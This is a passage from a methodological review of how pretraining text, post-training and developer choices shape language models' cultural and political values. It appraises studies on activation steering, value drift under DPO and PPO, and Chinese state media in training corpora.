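Together, the documents account for 49.5 points, but removing any one of them has no measurable effect. Adding up the individual effects doesn't give the 49.5-point total, because a million effects of 0.0000005 points come to about half a point. Each effect is calculated with all the other documents still there to take the missing one's place.

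An influence function measures the effect of a small change, so even a perfect calculation would give each document a score close to zero. The ranking would then depend heavily on approximation errors and chance differences between training runs. A list of the top ten documents might suggest that a few blogs taught the model to value family, even though any other ten would have had much the same effect. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many passages, although they were not studying cultural values.

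Researchers can calculate influence for whole groups of documents by adding up the individual scores. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) did this with collections of training samples to study why multilingual models sometimes copy a word instead of translating it. For cultural values, the groups could be Chinese family blogs and American textbooks about Chinese consumers. Adding the scores would average out some of the noise, but it would still miss 99% of the effect in the example above.

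The only direct test is to remove a whole group of documents and retrain the model. In this example, a researcher who removed half the documents would see a change of half a point and might conclude that the documents hardly mattered. Removing nearly all of them would reveal the effect but also change the topics in the corpus, so the researcher would need to replace them with text on the same topics.

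### Changing the model's internal activations

Researchers can start with a model's processing rather than with documents, and look for the part that affects its cultural answers. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. In *activation steering*, researchers change these numbers and measure the effect on the answer.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried this with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones, and the other from concern with security and survival to self-expression. They used Gemini, a Google model, to help turn survey questions into 600 dilemmas, each with two options. In one dilemma, a company considers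 replacing religious holidays with days off that employees can choose.

They gave each model half of the dilemmas with the secular option attached and again with the traditional option, and recorded the activations. The average difference between the two sets is a *steering vector*, v. On the remaining dilemmas, they changed the activations h at four layers to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength and direction of the change. They repeated the process for the other dimension and measured the probability that the model gave to each option.

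Steering changed the answers, and a negative α moved them in the opposite direction. But for every point the models moved along the intended dimension, they also moved an average of 0.72 to 0.81 points along the other. Dang and colleagues note that the two dimensions are also correlated across countries (r = 0.474) and suggest that the models reflect this pattern. The vectors could also overlap for a simpler reason, such as a shared difference in tone between the two kinds of option. Steering also reduced Gemma's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 60.8% to 56.4%.

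Like a prompt experiment, this provides causal evidence about a finished model. It shows that changing a pattern of activations changes the answer, but not whether Chinese family blogs, American textbooks or other text created the pattern. Dang and colleagues wrote their dilemmas in English, so the experiment also doesn't show whether changing the same pattern affects answers in Chinese.

Combining steering with attribution might help researchers trace a cultural output to particular documents. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research by Kowal and colleagues, who measured influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the model's ability to predict a text, and found examples of the intended trait more directly. Researchers could similarly rank groups of documents by how far they push the model along the traditional–secular direction. They would then need to retrain the model without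 the highest-ranked groups and check whether both the activations and the advice had changed.

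## How can pretraining text be separated from post-training and the developer's choices?

Most of the documents that Farid and colleagues matched to OLMo's moral judgements came from pretraining, but that doesn't mean pretraining determined the judgements. As the Apertus example showed, values can also come from example answers, preference judgements, the system prompt and a developer's rules about what to refuse.

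Post-training can also create a gap between languages. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored models' answers for Arabic cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 when prompted in Arabic, 3.26 in English and 3.07 in Chinese. A model that specialises in Arabic showed a similar drop, which the researchers attribute partly to its training on cultural values being almost entirely in Arabic. If they are right, training data caused part of that model's gap. But its developer chose that data to shape the model's values, so the gap is not evidence of what the model learned from ordinary Arabic writing.

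### How values change during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during post-training to see when their answers to contested questions changed. They started with four base models, which had only been through pretraining. Two were from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The first stage was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model on example answers. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of the models on WildChat, which contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated.

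The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each saved copy of a model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o. For each topic and stance, they calculated

M = v(end) − v(start)

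where v is the average probability of that stance at the start or end of a training stage. They also measured how soon v came close to its highest or lowest value.

On immigration, fine-tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point, but that of a supportive answer by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

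The researchers classified 500 of the neutral examples from WildChat and found that 62% were refusals rather than balanced discussions. They think these refusals came from GPT-3.5. OpenAI's decisions about what GPT-3.5 should refuse could therefore have affected a Llama model that OpenAI had no part in making.

Because the comparison used the same base model for both datasets, it is good evidence that the choice of fine-tuning data changes the stances a model expresses. It's less clear which feature of the data was responsible, since WildChat was also more than five times as large and had a different style. Some of the early change may have come from the base models learning to answer questions directly.

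Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's values. But their metric M measures change during post-training, and they left the influence of pretraining for future work. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of a finished model's stance came from its pretraining text.

### Different results from the same preference data

The next stage, *preference optimisation*, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets and three algorithms.

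- PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher scores. A penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point.
- DPO directly makes the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones, using the starting model as a reference.
- SimPO does without the reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the two answers.

They report that this stage usually changed the models' stances very little, but some of the changes were large. With one of the datasets, SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, more than the 15-point rise in support for immigration after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

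The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style, not in the position they took. To find out whether this explained the small changes, the researchers had a large Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two datasets from these answers, one marking the supportive answers as better and the other marking the opposing answers as better.

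The table shows how much the probability of the favoured stance changed for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat, in percentage points.

| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
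| Death penalty | Oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

The same answers and labels had almost no effect with PPO but a very large one with DPO, so a developer's technical choices can determine whether the values in the data appear in the finished model.

The explanation for these differences is less certain. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances the model already tends to take and moves it only partway towards others. That doesn't fit the result for abortion, where the model's opposition rose by 90 points and so ended at 90% or higher. DPO's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, was also 20 times that of the other two algorithms. This could explain some of DPO's larger effect.

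### What comparisons between developers can show

Finished chatbots from different companies differ in their post-training and their developers' other choices as well as in their corpus. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but the ratings depend on both how a model writes and how it judges writing.

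The ratings differed by the model's region of origin and by the language of the prompt. The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The figures the American models rated much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison changes the developer and the language together, whereas Hu and colleagues' experiment varied them separately.

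Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that a model's region affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation of its answers, and that these influences are hard to separate, although their article's title suggests a cause. They also found significant differences among American models. American companies probably train on much of the same English web text, though their corpora are not identical, so these differences suggest that other choices matter too.

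In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from an online debating site, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They scored the answers on six dimensions of national culture developed by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. On all six, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as people in the two countries.

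That comparison exaggerates the gap because it used only the statements on which the two groups responded differently. The next table gives the scores for all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The American models were prompted in English and the Chinese models in Chinese.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
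| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Focus on achievement | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On every dimension, the two American models differed more from each other than the American average differed from the Chinese average. On individualism, for example, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 were 0.20 apart, while the two countries' averages were 0.12 apart. The same four models had also labelled which dimension each statement measured and in which direction, although human checks of a sample broadly supported the labels.

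Negru and colleagues consider instruction tuning a more plausible source of the differences than pretraining. They reason that the web is so large and varied that developers are unlikely to have manipulated their pretraining data substantially. But pretraining corpora can differ without manipulation. A company that expects mostly Chinese users has good reason to collect more Chinese text, and that text will reflect what Chinese publishers post and censors remove.

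Negru and colleagues' other main result, that changing the prompt language made no significant difference for most combinations of model and dimension, doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training either. Post-training could have rewarded the same positions in every language, or the models could be applying what they learned from Chinese text when they answer in English, as in case C of the earlier example. Negru and colleagues may be right about instruction tuning, but they tested only finished models, which had all been through both stages.

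### Comparing a base model with its assistant version

A more direct test compares a base model with the assistant that the same developer made from it. Let Y(d, t) be the outcome for a model with pretraining corpus d and post-training t, with the prompt fixed and the results averaged over seeds. The comparison estimates

Y(d1, t1) − Y(d1, none)

which is the effect of the whole of post-training on that particular base model.

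Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of models from three Western and four Chinese developers. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably and swapped the countries' order, so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not look like a political preference.

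In six of the seven pairs, post-training shifted the model as one would expect from its developer's country: Western models became less favourable to China and Chinese models more favourable. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most and was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Its base model was close to neutral on China, while the assistant favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1.

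Two of the pairs are hard to interpret. The base version of GLM behaved so differently from the others that it may already have been trained on instructions, and the base version of Mistral gave almost no probability to either of the permitted answers. Four of the other five pairs moved in the expected direction, which could easily happen by chance. The evidence is therefore strong for Qwen but weaker for a general rule about developers.

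Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. The Qwen result is strong evidence that a largely Chinese corpus is not enough to make a model favour China on this test. But pretraining might still be necessary for the bias. A base model has to predict text by many kinds of writer, so Chinese and American views could cancel out in its answers. Post-training could then lead the model to answer consistently like one of those kinds of writer. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that their test does not detect.

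Their results also give no clear evidence that post-training widens the gap between languages. The assistants were on average 0.52 log-odds more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, compared with 0.32 for the base models, but the difference of about 0.20 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.66).

All seven base models leaned more towards China in Chinese. However, the researchers had a language model translate the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and that style could itself have prompted more pro-Chinese answers. The result therefore doesn't establish that Chinese pretraining text contributes to the gap. Repeating the test with a plainer translation would help show how much the style mattered.

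### Giving different base models the same post-training

To isolate pretraining, researchers can give base models with different corpora exactly the same post-training. This estimates

Y(d1, t1) − Y(d0, t1)

which is the training-data effect defined at the beginning, provided the base models differ only in their corpora.

An older study shows what can go wrong when models differ in both pretraining and post-training. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested whether models trained on more of a culture's language give answers closer to those of its people. The researchers gave four models 30 questions from the World Values Survey, in Arabic and English. The models answered as 303 real survey respondents from Egypt and 303 from the United States, matched on characteristics such as age, sex and education. The researchers then compared each answer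 with that respondent's own, giving partial credit for nearby answers on a scale.

The table shows the similarity to the Egyptian answers, where 100 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Main training languages | English prompts | Arabic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 47.1 | 50.2 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | Mostly English | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| AceGPT-Chat | LLaMA-2-Chat with further Arabic and English training | 46.2 | 49.5 |
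| mT0-XXL | A more balanced mixture of many languages | 45.2 | 46.7 |

The results don't follow the share of Arabic in the training text. GPT-3.5 did best in Arabic despite its mostly English corpus, while mT0 had the lowest average over the two languages. On a stricter measure counting only exact matches, however, mT0 had the second-highest average. GPT-3.5 was larger than the others, and the models from different developers also differed in design, sources of text and post-training. The researchers acknowledge that they did not know what text many of the models were trained on. They also left out models trained only on Arabic because the available ones had too little instruction tuning to answer the questions.

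The most informative comparison is between AceGPT and the LLaMA model that its developers trained further to make it. Switching from English to Arabic lowered LLaMA's similarity to the Egyptian answers by 3.3 points but raised AceGPT's by 3.3. The extra training therefore changed the effect of the prompt language by 6.6 points. Lu and colleagues could not measure this kind of interaction with finished models alone.

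Even here, the cause could be that AceGPT handles Arabic questions better, not that it learned Egyptian values. Its similarity to the American answers also fell, by 9 points in English and 11 in Arabic. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture. It may also have become worse at answering in the role of a survey respondent.

### Crossing the two stages

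The most complete design trains models on every combination of two pretraining corpora and two sets of post-training data, which gives four kinds of model. Suppose corpus d1 contains many stories that favour putting family first, and d0 contains matched stories that do not, as in the controlled experiments on pretraining text. Post-training set t1 includes example answers that recommend the family option, and t0 replaces them with neutral ones. The invented percentages below show how often each kind of model recommends the family option.

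| Pretraining | Neutral post-training (t0) | Family-minded post-training (t1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the family stories (d0) | 30% | 40% |
| With the family stories (d1) | 35% | 75% |

The stories raise the figure by 5 points with neutral post-training but by 35 with family-minded post-training. Likewise, family-minded post-training adds 10 points without the stories and 40 with them. The interaction is

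(75 − 35) − (40 − 30) = 30 points

These 30 points appear only when a model gets both the stories and the family-minded examples. This could happen if the examples teach the model to recommend the family option, but it recognises many situations as family conflicts only because of the stories.

We can use this design to answer several questions, but not to determine what percentage of the difference pretraining caused. The first model (30%) and the last (75%) differ by 45 points. If we add the stories first and then change the post-training, the stories account for 5 of those points, or 11%. If we change the post-training first, they account for 35 points, or 78%. Averaging the two results gives 44%, but that is only a rule for dividing up the interaction, and the experiment can't show that the division is correct.

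Comparing a base model with its assistant has the same limitation. The family-minded examples added 40 points to models trained on d1, but would have added only 10 without the stories. A developer who tested only models trained on d1 would see just the 40-point increase, and might conclude that the examples caused nearly all of the 45-point difference.

Whether two stages appear to interact also depends on the scale. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 90% to only 96%. Two stages could therefore have separate, constant effects in log-odds and still appear to interact in percentages. Researchers should choose the scale in advance and report all four results.

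Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on the same fine-tuning and preference data. With DPO, reversing the preference labels from support to opposition raised the probability of opposing immigration by 48 points in the smallest Llama model but by only 18 in the smallest Qwen model. For action on climate change, the figures were 59 and 13. The effect of post-training therefore seems to depend on the base model. But Llama and Qwen also differ in size and design, so we can't attribute the difference in effect to their pretraining text.

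A full experiment would train several models of the same design, with different seeds, for each of the four combinations of pretraining text and post-training. If σ is the standard deviation between training runs and there are m runs per combination, the standard error of the average effect of either stage is σ/√m, and the standard error of the interaction between the stages is 2σ/√m. Measuring the interaction as precisely as an average effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

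The experimenter would also have to check that the post-training data are neutral. Existing datasets may be unsuitable because many contain answers from other companies' chatbots. If GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, for example, both groups of models could learn some of the values OpenAI trained into it.

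## What did six combined studies of state media in training data establish?

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies that together combine corpus counts, retraining and bilingual audits. Used alone, corpus counts don't establish causation, retraining is usually limited to small models, and bilingual audits don't change the corpus. Waight, Yang and colleagues conclude that governments that control the media already influence chatbots through training data.

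The six studies examine political slant, which is easier to trace than most other aspects of culture. China's central government directs newspapers to print articles it has scripted, so this text has a known source and purpose. Waight and colleagues combined 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had classified as following these scripts with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call the combined collection *state-coordinated media*.

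### State-coordinated text in a public corpus

In the first study, the researchers searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using a score that ranges from 0, for documents with no sequences in common, to 1, for documents with the same sequences in the same proportions. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents with 100 different sequences each would reach that score if they shared 20.

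About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24.0%, depending on the keywords. For documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

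Most matching documents shared only some passages with the state-coordinated articles, and only 12% came from a known Chinese government or news website. Waight and colleagues think official phrasing more often reaches the corpus by spreading across the Chinese internet. Matching wording does not show that a document shares the articles' opinions, because an overseas website that quoted a Party statement to criticise it could also match.

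The article and Waight and colleagues' companion website both describe the 1.64% as about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. That comparison counts state-coordinated text wherever it appeared on the web, but counts Wikipedia text only on pages with a Wikipedia web address (0.0402%), which leaves out copies of its articles on other sites. In a fairer test, the researchers also searched for the text of about 746,000 Wikipedia articles and found matches in 0.13% of the CulturaX documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

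Comparing web addresses alone also happens to give a ratio of 41, because 1.65% of the documents came from Chinese government or court websites. But this ratio covers all documents from those websites, which publish much more than scripted news.

Even a ratio of 12 makes it hard to argue that Chinese state text is too rare to matter. The study can't show how much of it reached GPT or Claude, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data and may filter web text more heavily than the creators of CulturaX did.

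### What commercial models can complete

To find out whether commercial models had trained on state-coordinated media, the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other CulturaX documents, and 1,000 that best distinguished the other documents. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character edits needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the longer ending's length.

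Three versions of GPT and two of Claude completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases. The researchers chose especially distinctive and common phrases, so the rates don't measure what share of state media the models had memorised.

A model might complete a slogan only because the slogan has just one plausible ending. To check this, the researchers looked for other endings in a sample of CulturaX. They found only one ending for 44% of the ordinary phrases, compared with 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, so predictability is unlikely to explain why the models completed them at least as often as the ordinary ones.

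The researchers also tested longer passages. They randomly chose three sentences from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. A model given the first half of a passage nearly reproduced the second half in 50 cases, 26 of them involving Claude Opus.

Some of these passages are weak evidence because they are formulaic. Several are condolence messages from Xi Jinping, including one after a plane fire in Moscow and one after the explosion in Beirut, and they express grief in almost the same words. A model that had learned the formula could complete a message it had never seen. But Opus also completed a passage about the political loyalty of legal officials without an error, which is harder to explain that way.

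These results make it unlikely that OpenAI and Anthropic had filtered out all the state-coordinated text. They don't show whether the text changed the models' answers about China, since a model can complete a slogan without giving answers that favour the party that coined it.

### Training Llama on scripted news

In the third study, the researchers varied the training text by continuing to pretrain copies of Llama 2 13b, a 13-billion-parameter Meta model that had trained on very little Chinese. One copy trained on scripted news. Another trained on unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. A third trained on other Chinese text from CulturaX, matched only by length.

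They saved each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and fine-tuned every saved copy on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English. Each saved copy then answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama model that had been fine-tuned only on the instructions.

After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The charts in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* show that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and that scripted news had the strongest effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on extra web text answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no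 and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on scripted news answered that China was a democracy.

The researchers tested a small Llama model both with and without the scripted text, a comparison that bilingual audits lack. Scripted news affected answers in Chinese more than answers in English, so it could help create a gap between the two languages.

When the researchers also asked the questions in other languages, the effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and weaker in Korean, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Of the three East Asian written languages, traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with the simplified Chinese of the scripted articles, followed by Japanese and then Korean. This suggests that the influence depended partly on particular characters and words, and was not just a general change in how the model represented China.

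The scripted news had a larger effect than either the web text or the unscripted articles. This makes it less likely that any Chinese text would have had the same effect, or that news about official events was enough. But the topics were matched only loosely, with categories as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have covered more flattering subjects. Official scripts also tend to repeat set phrases, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that repetition from the effect of the opinions.

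It is much less certain whether the same text would have a similar effect on a commercial model. The added text came last in pretraining, which Waight and colleagues acknowledge probably increased its influence. Also, every document in the scripted condition was scripted, whereas only about one in 60 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state-coordinated media. A closer imitation of CulturaX would mix about 1,050 scripted documents into 64,000.

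To save computing power, the researchers used *low-rank updates*, which restrict how training can change a model's weights. A block of weights with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers. At rank 32, the setting in the main experiment, training adjusts only 320,000 numbers, which together determine the change to the whole block. The results were similar at rank 8, but the researchers did not test ordinary training, in which every weight can change separately.

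The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were. GPT-4o had to choose between two answers, so one warmer adjective might have decided the choice. Scripted news still had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer separately, which is some reassurance. GPT-4o's judgments could be politically biased, but it judged all three conditions, so bias would not easily explain why scripted news had more effect than the other texts.

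The published margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and found a similar pattern, so a quirk of one run is unlikely to explain the result, although both models come from the same family.

Post-training could also weaken the effect. When the researchers fine-tuned on instructions translated into Chinese, scripted news made less difference to the Chinese answers. Commercial chatbots presumably get much more post-training in Chinese, so the same pretraining text might affect them less.

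### Comparing answers in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested whether commercial models show the pattern expected from the Llama experiment. In a preregistered experiment, GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries in both Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers. They read both answers in the same language, one of them translated, without knowing which came from the Chinese prompt.

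For questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable. For the other questions, the average was 52.8%. If GPT-3.5 were simply more positive in Chinese, the second figure should also have been well above 50%.

However, the 52.8% average may hide real differences between questions. The questions about other countries seemed to fall into two groups, with most assistants choosing the Chinese-prompted answer in one group and the English-prompted answer in the other. The average was close to 50% partly because these differences cancelled out.

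In a larger audit, researchers put 828 questions about six countries to four models and used GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges. On China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. On Russia and North Korea, the figures ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%. There was no clear pattern for the United States or the United Kingdom. Correcting for the model judges' errors with human judgements barely changed the results.

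Chinese state media helps justify other authoritarian governments, so the results for Russia and North Korea fit the researchers' explanation. But Chinese people who have never read a scripted article may also write more favourably about those countries than Americans do.

Hiding the source of the answers and including other countries make the measurement more trustworthy, but the results could still come from post-training or from GPT using the language as a clue about the user.

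Waight and colleagues argue that English is a reasonable counterfactual because it dominates training corpora and models seem to use it as an internal reference point. But the English answers come from a model that may also have trained on state media. And if English-language news is unusually critical of China, the English and Chinese answers could differ even without any Chinese propaganda in the training data.

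Some of the questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, were also more pointed than those most people ask. In the fifth study, the researchers therefore used real questions and requests that mentioned Xi or the Chinese Communist Party. They took 822 from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

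That makes it unlikely that the researchers' choice of questions created the gap. However, users wrote the prompts in Chinese, so only the English versions were translations, and the study had no questions on other topics for comparison. The fifth study is useful evidence that the gap affects real users, but it adds little about the cause.

Such conversations are also a small part of chatbot use. The researchers' figures from a hand-checked sample imply that about 1.7% of Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a prompt about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those in the sample asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% asked for information or an opinion.

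The researchers also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, whether they were in Chinese or English. The choice of developer can therefore affect answers more consistently than the choice of language, though this comparison can't separate the effect of DeepSeek's corpus from that of its post-training.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

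If state control of the media helps cause the gap in Chinese, similar gaps should appear in the languages of other countries that control their press. In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, such as Iceland, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. One government's treatment of the media could therefore affect a large share of the text available in each language.

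The researchers asked two GPT models and two Claude models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, with about 134 questions per country. The models answered in the national language and in English, and a model judge chose which answer was more favourable. The researchers then compared the results with press-freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders.

The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language.

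This makes it less likely that the gap comes from something specific to Chinese. It also makes deliberate post-training less plausible as a general explanation, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models more favourable to Turkmenistan in Turkmen.

The researchers also tested whether answers in some languages are more favourable to every government. As a placebo test, they asked models about the United States and China in each national language, and generally did not find the same relationship with press freedom. However, models tended to be somewhat more favourable to China in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

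The pattern could also come from the English answers, if English text is harsher about countries with little press freedom. To test this, the researchers replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese as the comparison language, using 30% of the questions. The results held except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. They also held with most other measures of media freedom. The differences were much smaller for questions about leaders, especially with Claude, which tended not to judge politicians.

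The countries differ in many other ways that these checks can't control for. The six in the highest press-freedom category are Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Lithuania, Norway and Sweden, all in northern Europe. The six in the lowest are India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. People in the second group may write more proudly about their countries for reasons unrelated to the media. Governments may also produce a larger share of online text in some languages because few other organisations publish much in them, so a poor country with a free press could show the same pattern.

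The study also covers only 37 countries, and neighbouring ones resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than the 4,941 questions suggest. Researchers could strengthen it by comparing countries with similar incomes and amounts of online text. They could also measure the share of state-written text in each language's part of a corpus and check whether it predicts the gap better than the press-freedom score does.

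### Do the six studies add up?

Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but they argue that the influence of state media control best fits all six results. This is *inference to the best explanation*, which means choosing the hypothesis that would, if true, explain the evidence better than its rivals.

The table compares their explanation with three others. "Expected" means the explanation predicts the result, and "no prediction" means it is compatible with the result but gives no reason to expect it.

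| Result | State media control | Patriotic writing by ordinary people | Language as a clue about the user | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude complete state phrases | Expected | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Scripted news affects Llama more than other Chinese text | Expected | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Answers about China are more favourable in Chinese | Expected | Expected | Expected | Possible |
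| The gap is larger where the press is less free | Expected | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |

Only state media control leads us to expect all four results. Its advantage over the rival explanations is greatest in the first two rows, which concern what the models trained on and how a small model responds to scripted text. The rivals do better in the last two rows, which concern commercial models' opinions.

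Several of the studies also share weaknesses, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the fourth study's result would occur 90% of the time if state media were the cause, and 60% of the time if models were using language as a clue. That result multiplies the odds in favour of state media by 1.5. Suppose also that, given that result, the fifth study is about 95% likely to find the same thing with real users' questions under either explanation. Finding it then leaves the odds unchanged.

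A more serious problem is that state media, patriotic writing and post-training could all contribute to the gap. Suppose again that the Chinese-prompted answer is the more favourable one in 75% of comparisons. If OpenAI retrained GPT without state-coordinated text, the figure might fall to 73% or to 55%, and all six studies could have had the same results in either case. The studies give good reason to think that state media contributes to the gap, but they don't show how much.

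The size of the effect also depends on the comparison corpus. State media control includes censorship as well as scripted articles, so removing the 3.1 million matching documents from CulturaX would not restore the critical articles that censors deleted or journalists never dared to write. The third study tested the effect of adding scripted articles, which is only part of the researchers' claim. They acknowledge that none of their experiments can fully show what a real system would be like without the products of state media control.

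The developer of an open multilingual model could directly test how much the scripts contribute by retraining the model without the matching documents and repeating the bilingual audit. If the gap shrank by only a few points, state-coordinated text would be a minor cause of the gap in that model, though all six original results would still be valid.

The published audits, run between late 2023 and early 2025, used models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The researchers repeated the memorisation, bilingual and cross-country studies with newer models for the companion website. A smaller gap between languages in a newer model would not necessarily mean less influence from state media. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap by translating every question internally, while state media continued to affect the answers in all languages.

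### Could the same approach work for culture?

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They suggest the argument also applies to religious denominations and companies. Scripture and official school textbooks may meet these conditions. Attitudes to family duty mostly don't, because millions of people express them in different words and without coordination.

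The first two studies would therefore be the hardest to adapt, because both depend on shared wording.

The third study would adapt better, and the family-story experiment proposed earlier has much the same design. Testing the advice in more languages, as Waight and colleagues did, would also show how far the effect spreads.

The most useful features to copy in the bilingual audit are hiding the source of each answer and including questions on other topics, with results reported separately for each topic.

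A version of the cross-country study could replace press-freedom scores with survey measures of how strongly people in each country put family before personal goals. If training text reflects these attitudes, models should give more family-minded advice in the languages of countries with higher scores. However, the surveys would measure people's attitudes, not the text they write. The 70% rule would also leave out Arabic, Spanish and English, and with them much of the world's cultural variation.

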